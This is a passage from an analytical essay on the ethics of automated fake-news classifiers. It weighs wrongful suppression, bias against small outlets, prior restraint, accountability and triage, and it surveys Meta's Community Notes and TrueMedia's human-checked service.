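A defender of the classifier can point out that doing nothing also harms people, because all 10,000 fake articles stay up. At the new-topic rates, hiding the flagged articles reduces total harm if leaving one fake article up is, on average, more than 5.7 times as bad as hiding one real article. This could well be true of false advice about a poison but is very unlikely to be true of celebrity gossip, so a platform would need different thresholds for different subjects. *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout* (Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami,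 2025) also cites evidence that fake news can go on affecting people after a retraction, so a slow and careful check can come too late.

This reply is flawed because it adds up harms to different people. The publisher of a true story has a complaint against the platform that hid it, and hiding 9,498 fake articles on the same day doesn't resolve that complaint. People who accept this reasoning about wrongful convictions should probably accept some of it here, although losing readers is a much smaller harm than going to prison.

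Platforms can also act only on articles that a classifier scores as very likely to be fake. When Meta changed its moderation rules in January 2025, it raised the confidence it requires before reducing the reach of a post suspected of breaking its policies, according to the free-speech organisation FIRE. A higher threshold hides fewer real articles but misses more fake ones. It helps only if the scores stay reliable on new material, and DistilBERT's scores were not reliable at the threshold its developer would have chosen.

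### Which outlets bear the errors

A classifier would wrongly flag some outlets more often than others. Suppose two outlets each publish 20 true stories a week. One writes about familiar subjects in a familiar style, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.57% of its stories, or about one every nine weeks. The other is a new outlet covering subjects missing from the training data, and the classifier wrongly flags 5.5% of its stories, or a little more than one a week. The new outlet would soon have a reputation for fake news, even though all its stories are true.

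Lange and Lechterman, in *Combating disinformation with AI*, warn that language software may treat one community's way of writing as the norm for truth-telling and misclassify messages from marginalised groups. Aïmeur and colleagues similarly warn that a program that has learned to distrust the style of writers with a bad history may go on suppressing them after they have changed their behaviour.

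The clearest measurements of these disparities come from hate speech detection, where classifiers have wrongly labelled tweets in African American English as toxic at disproportionate rates and made similar mistakes with statements such as "I am gay". Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) review this work in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* and note that research on bias in judging truth had examined the labels people give, but not yet how those biases affect a classifier's predictions.

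For news, the evidence that classifiers produce more false positives for small, foreign or dissenting outlets than for large ones is more indirect. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy varied widely on unfamiliar publishers, and in Lai's, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected more true entertainment stories than true hard news stories. Neither result establishes a difference between these kinds of outlets. Such a difference is plausible, but researchers should measure it by comparing false positive rates on true stories from each kind.

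Fact-checking organisations are unequally distributed across the world. Neumann and colleagues report 136 per billion people in North America, 133 in Europe, 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. An evidence-based program that searches existing fact-checks will therefore find less about a claim from Lagos or Dhaka than about one from Chicago, and more computing power won't help if nobody has written the fact-checks.

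### Four ways to be wronged by a mistake

Most work on algorithmic fairness deals with decisions about one person at a time, such as hiring, but a news story concerns several people at once. Neumann and colleagues therefore extend a framework of "informational justice" developed by the information scholar Kay Mathiesen. The table applies this framework to an invented case, in which a small radio station for an immigrant community reports that a landlord is evicting tenants illegally.

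| Role | In the example | Kind of justice | Possible wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the story | The station | Participatory | The platform hides its true reports more often than other outlets' |
| Subject of the story | The landlord and the tenants | Recognitional | A false story damages somebody's reputation without a warning |
| Seeker of information | The station's listeners | Distributive | They lose a true report, or get less protection from false ones |
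| Source of evidence | Tenants who report a false claim about the evictions | Epistemic | The system gives their testimony too little weight |

The framework shows how fixing one unfairness can cause another. After complaints that misinformation labels were biased against conservatives, Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources. Neumann and colleagues point out that this may have answered the sources' complaint but harmed conservative readers by making them more likely to see misinformation.

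One proposal is to compare error rates between groups of outlets or readers, depending on the concern. An auditor should compare false positives if the concern is silenced outlets, and false negatives if it is unprotected readers. The proposal also includes monitoring the whole system, because mistakes at one stage can make those at the next stage worse.

Even if a classifier has the same error rates for every group of outlets, its flags are less reliable for groups that publish less fake news. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5.5%, only 15% of flagged articles are fake in a group whose articles are 1% fake, compared with 88% in a group whose articles are 30% fake. An outlet in the first group could reasonably object to a platform that treats flags the same way for both groups.

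Editors constantly judge articles by their source, and they have good reasons to, despite the objection that this is unfair. In the BuzzFeed collection that Potthast and colleagues studied, fake articles were far more common among hyperpartisan publishers than among mainstream ones. Source ratings are also fairer than judgements based on, say, an author's dialect, because a publisher earns its record and can improve it.

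This is a good defence of giving a publisher's record some weight, but it doesn't justify deciding the case on the record alone. Hiding every article from the right-wing publishers, which had the worst record in that collection, would still have hidden more true articles than fake ones. The defence also doesn't apply to a new outlet, which has no record. If a classifier flags a new outlet because its pages resemble those of low-quality websites, the outlet is being held responsible for other people's mistakes.

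### Free expression and prior restraint

In law, prior restraint means preventing speech before publication, for example through a licensing system or a court order, instead of penalising it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints by the government are unconstitutional, partly because the public cannot judge whether a censor was right to stop an article it never sees. Delay can also destroy the value of news. If a platform blocks a story about a plan to close a library and restores it after the council has stopped hearing objections, its readers learn of the plan too late to object.

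A classifier that screens articles as users upload them acts before publication, as a licensing office does. A human censor has to read each article, which limits how much a government can censor. Verma's linear classifier processed about 3,000 articles per second on an ordinary computer, and at that speed it would screen a million articles in less than six minutes.

The usual reply is that platforms, unlike governments, are free to choose what they carry, and their users can publish elsewhere. Lange and Lechterman accept a limited version of this. A channel's owner may set terms of service that restrict disinformation and enforce them by removing content or limiting access, but not by imposing further punishment. Without such terms, cutting off a user may be an arbitrary breach of contract. Governments have a stronger duty to tolerate misleading speech, because they can coerce people and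 because citizens need free expression to hold them to account.

Strictly speaking, the charge of prior restraint applies to states, including a state that orders platforms to filter news on its behalf. But being free to publish elsewhere is little help to a local outlet that gets most of its readers through one platform. The larger the platform, the more its filter affects whether an article has an audience, whether or not the filtering legally counts as prior restraint.

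Some responses to false news do not restrict speech. A fact-check, for example, adds speech and leaves the original in place. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued in January 2025 that censorship is generally the wrong answer to misinformation, but counted fact-checking among the tools that platforms could use without censoring.

Lange and Lechterman are more cautious about labels. In 2021, Facebook automatically added a link to official information to any post that mentioned vaccines. They object that this cast doubt on posts with nothing wrong in them, and call it a potentially objectionable restriction on expressive liberty. That description seems too strong for a link that leaves the post readable and makes no claim about it. The objection is stronger for a label that calls a true post false, since that undermines the author's credibility.

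### Who gets to decide what is false

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once said that he did not want Facebook to be the "arbiter of truth". FIRE replies that the company became the arbiter of the arbiter by choosing the fact-checkers. A developer who chooses a classifier's training labels is in the same position, and those choices involve value judgements that few users hear about.

Official expertise doesn't settle which claims are false. Lange and Lechterman recall that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many experts rejected calls for face masks and warned about contaminated surfaces, then reversed both positions. A platform that had strictly enforced the first advice would have suppressed posts that turned out to be right. States also have a conflict of interest, because many of the claims they would judge are about themselves. High accuracy on a test set would not prevent a government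 from misusing a detector. Aïmeur and colleagues imagine one that is more than 95% accurate, which some governments then use to censor the opposition and suppress material about protests.

One answer to these objections is that platforms can't avoid influencing what people believe. They have to put posts in some order, and even an order based on clicks favours some claims over others. A platform therefore isn't neutral just because it doesn't use a classifier. But this doesn't justify every ranking criterion, and a platform that ranks by reliability should be able to defend how it measures reliability.

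A better answer, at least for plain factual claims, is that the authority can come from evidence anyone can inspect. If the council's minutes record the vote, a reader doesn't have to trust the platform to accept that it took place. This answer works only for systems that consult evidence, because with a content-only classifier the reader has to defer to a score.

A related charge is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, and one of his examples was the rule that judges may keep evidence from a jury if it would probably mislead them. A platform that hides a story to keep readers from being misled treats them somewhat like that jury.

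Lange and Lechterman describe several of the wrongs behind the charge, though they don't use the term. People who receive special warnings because somebody considers them susceptible may infer that the sender thinks they are less intelligent. Covert methods are worse, because they bypass people's reasoning and so disrespect them as rational agents. Their example is Minneapolis's attempt to have influential personalities spread official messages during the trial over George Floyd's murder. Secretly lowering a story in people's feeds seems open to the same criticism.

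The objection that filtering news is paternalistic does not apply when a story is hidden to protect someone other than the reader. In India, for example, false rumours on WhatsApp led a mob to murder the people the rumours were about, and stopping those rumours would have protected the victims. The objection also does not apply when users choose to install a filter and can turn it off.

Goldman's example also suggests that some paternalism is justified, since few people want to abolish the rules of evidence. But the judge is supposed to know something about what misleads juries. To justify hiding a story for the reader's own good, the platform must be better able than the reader to tell whether it is true. If its classifier flagged the library story because of the words "video" and "image", the platform is less able to tell than a reader who attended the meeting.

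### Decisions that nobody can answer for

Suppose a classifier scores a news story about a council's vote on a library as false, and the publisher asks who decided that. The moderator relied on the score. The developer trained the classifier on labels from a company that had rated other websites and never saw the story. All three may be describing their roles truthfully, but none of them judged whether the council had voted.

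Aïmeur and colleagues describe an accountability gap in automated news classification. They identify obligations to the media organisations whose work a program classifies and to the users who are supposed to trust the result, but consider how to meet them an open question. One suggestion is to publish a traceable justification for each decision so that outsiders can criticise it. They add that some organisations that supply credibility ratings are profit-making businesses with opaque methods, so training on their ratings adds another decision that outsiders can't examine.

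A fairly good reply to the objection that no one is responsible for a classifier's mistakes is that companies regularly answer for harms no employee chose. A bakery that sells contaminated bread can't excuse itself by saying that a machine mixed the dough. A platform could similarly accept responsibility for its classifier, publish its error rates on a sample of checked articles, and restore both the article and its lost audience after a mistake. Laws that require platforms to give reasons for moderation decisions are a start. On this view, the gap in responsibility results from how companies choose to use classifiers and isn't inherent in the technology.

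Human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the reviewer merely confirms the program's verdicts. Lange and Lechterman mention automation bias, the tendency to trust automated assessments too readily. A platform can test for it by adding articles it knows to be true to the review queue, flagged as false. If reviewers uphold most of those flags, their approval doesn't make anybody more accountable.

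Aïmeur and colleagues argue that if a platform lets a story through and later finds that it is fake, the platform should tell the users who saw it. The same duty presumably applies to readers who saw a true story labelled "false".

### The case for using classifiers anyway

The harms that classifiers are meant to prevent can be severe. Lange and Lechterman write that disinformation campaigns have contributed to lynchings, insurrections and even genocide. During the disorder in Britain in July and August 2024, X relied partly on notes written by its users. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the think tank Demos that these notes failed to mitigate the false information that fuelled the disorder, partly because most users never saw them.

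There is also far more material than people can check by hand. Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 American election season. Meanwhile, Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found that the world was still losing fact-checking projects under financial pressure, although most were continuing.

People make errors of judgement too. Neumann and colleagues note that *The New York Times* published claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and later acknowledged failures in its reporting. Labelling hateful posts can also take an emotional toll. However, non-experts can be useful. Neumann and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that the average rating from a small, politically balanced group of ordinary people correlated highly with the average rating from a few professional fact-checkers.

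It would be unreasonable to reject a classifier just because it makes mistakes, since whatever the platform did instead would also lead to mistakes.

A team that has time to check 5,000 of the million articles can expect to find about 50 fake ones if it picks articles at random. If it picks at random from the articles the classifier flagged, it can expect to find about 750 at the new-topic rates and about 3,200 at the ordinary test rates. Even a classifier whose flags are wrong 85% of the time therefore helps the team find about 15 times as many fake articles. This doesn't solve the problem of volume, because the team would still leave nearly 8,800 flagged fake articles unchecked, but no true article is removed because of an unchecked flag.

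### From removal to triage

How a platform uses flags therefore matters at least as much as how often they are right. The table compares four uses. In triage, the classifier only determines what human checkers should examine first.

| Use of a flag | Wrongful suppression | Unequal errors | Free expression | Authority and paternalism | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Applies fully | Applies fully | Applies fully, especially before publication | Applies fully | The publisher will probably notice and can object |
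| Downranking | Applies in part, since fewer people see the story | Applies | Weaker, since the story stays available | Strong if the platform does it secretly | Weakest, since the publisher may not know |
| Labelling | Mostly escapes it, though a wrong label damages credibility | Applies | Mostly escapes it | Weaker, since readers can still judge for themselves | Everyone can see the label and dispute it |
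| Triage | Escapes it unless a checker makes a mistake | Applies as unequal scrutiny | Escapes it until a checker acts | Passes to the checkers | A person can give reasons |

It is hard to defend removing a news story because a content-only classifier labeled it fake. Removal may be justified for a narrow class of dangerous falsehoods, but someone should first establish that the claim is false.

Downranking is a moderate compromise for readers, who can still find the story, but it can be worse than removal for the publisher. If nobody sees a story that was never removed, the publisher has little to appeal against unless the platform has to disclose the downranking, as EU law generally requires.

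Labelling respects readers more, provided the label links to evidence they can assess. A mistaken label still does harm. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, even mistaken labels without explanations made people believe true headlines less.

Triage avoids more objections than other uses of classifiers, but the objection about inequality still applies. Developers often define a claim worth checking as one that interests the general public, and Snopes has described its policy as writing about whatever most readers are asking about. A classifier trained on such choices will learn to repeat them. Neumann and colleagues object that a false rumour aimed at one immigrant community will then rank low, however dangerous it is to the people who hear it.

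A checking team could reduce this problem by reserving part of its time for reports from small communities and for articles chosen at random. Checking the random articles would also let the team estimate how many fakes the classifier misses, which it can't do from the flagged articles alone.

Another use, which doesn't fit the table neatly, is finding copies of a claim that a person has already checked and giving them the same label. The program then determines only whether two posts make the same claim, which is much easier than determining whether the claim is true. It can still mislabel a post that quotes a falsehood to debunk it.

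### What platforms do now

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, in which partner organisations checked posts and could rate them false. It would introduce Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes and rate each other's. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. FIRE reports that Meta also narrowed its use of automated flagging. For less serious violations of its rules, Meta would wait for a user to report the post, and any removal would need the agreement of several human reviewers.

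Meta's move to Community Notes answers some of the objections. No company or government decides which notes are right, and a note adds information without hiding anything. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) explains that fact-checkers' "false" ratings used to reduce a post's reach, whereas a note does not.

Community notes cover far fewer posts than fact-checking labels. Meta reported more than 50,000 published notes after a year and a half in the United States, or about 90 a day. Mündges compares this with the 49.34 million items that received a fact-checking label in the EU in 2025. He attributes most of the difference to automated matching, which applies fact-checking labels to copies of a debunked claim, while each copy needs its own note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes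 on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of the debunked posts on X.

Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the American programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sides may be right. The EU is a bigger market, and its total includes automatic copies. Volunteers may also be adding notes to posts that professional fact-checkers would not have chosen, so there could be many notes even if most posts debunked by professionals have none.

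Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out when it expands Community Notes. The Board answered in March 2026 in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It found that notes could enhance free expression if they were fast and numerous enough and had safeguards against manipulation. But it seriously doubted that they could deal with harmful misinformation, because of delays and the small number published.

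The Board also warned that the method itself could be unfair to minorities. The algorithm behind X's notes assumes that people disagree along a single line, such as left and right, and Meta gave the Board no reason to think that its own algorithm differs. Where religion, caste and language also divide people, groups that make up the majority could agree on a misleading note about a minority. The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or conflict, and to leave out repressive countries until it could show that it protects contributors' privacy.

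In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta says it still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. It describes notes as separate from content moderation.

On 9 September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It hopes the notes will eventually make its fact-checking programme there unnecessary, but has given no date. The next day, the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, since they often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The report comes from AFP, one of Meta's paid fact-checking partners, which therefore has an interest in the outcome. Mündges mainly objects that Meta hasn't explained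 what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checking.

Relying on volunteers has not prevented automation. Mündges cites a report that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. This is a gentler use of AI than a classifier that hides articles, because the program proposes a written correction that people can check, and the note still needs good ratings to appear. But if a few programs write most notes, an error they share could spread widely.

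TrueMedia, a non-profit service, combines the outputs of several detectors with the work of an in-house team of human specialists. Users can paste in a text to have its truth assessed, or submit an image or audio recording to find out whether AI generated it. The results include confidence scores, levels of uncertainty and notes on the context. The service closed in January 2025, partly because it was expensive to run, according to GeekWire, and Georgetown University then took it over. TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes a relaunch as a closed beta with a waiting list.

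TrueMedia's *Tools* states that a person checks every decision a model makes. The service's design also avoids many of the objections, since it gives assessments to people who ask for them and doesn't hide any content. A publisher could still suffer if a user shared a wrong assessment, but at least a person at Georgetown would have approved it. Human review limits speed and volume. If each check took ten minutes, one person working eight hours a day could review 48 items a day and would need 325 working days to go through the 15,553 articles flagged at the ordinary test rates.
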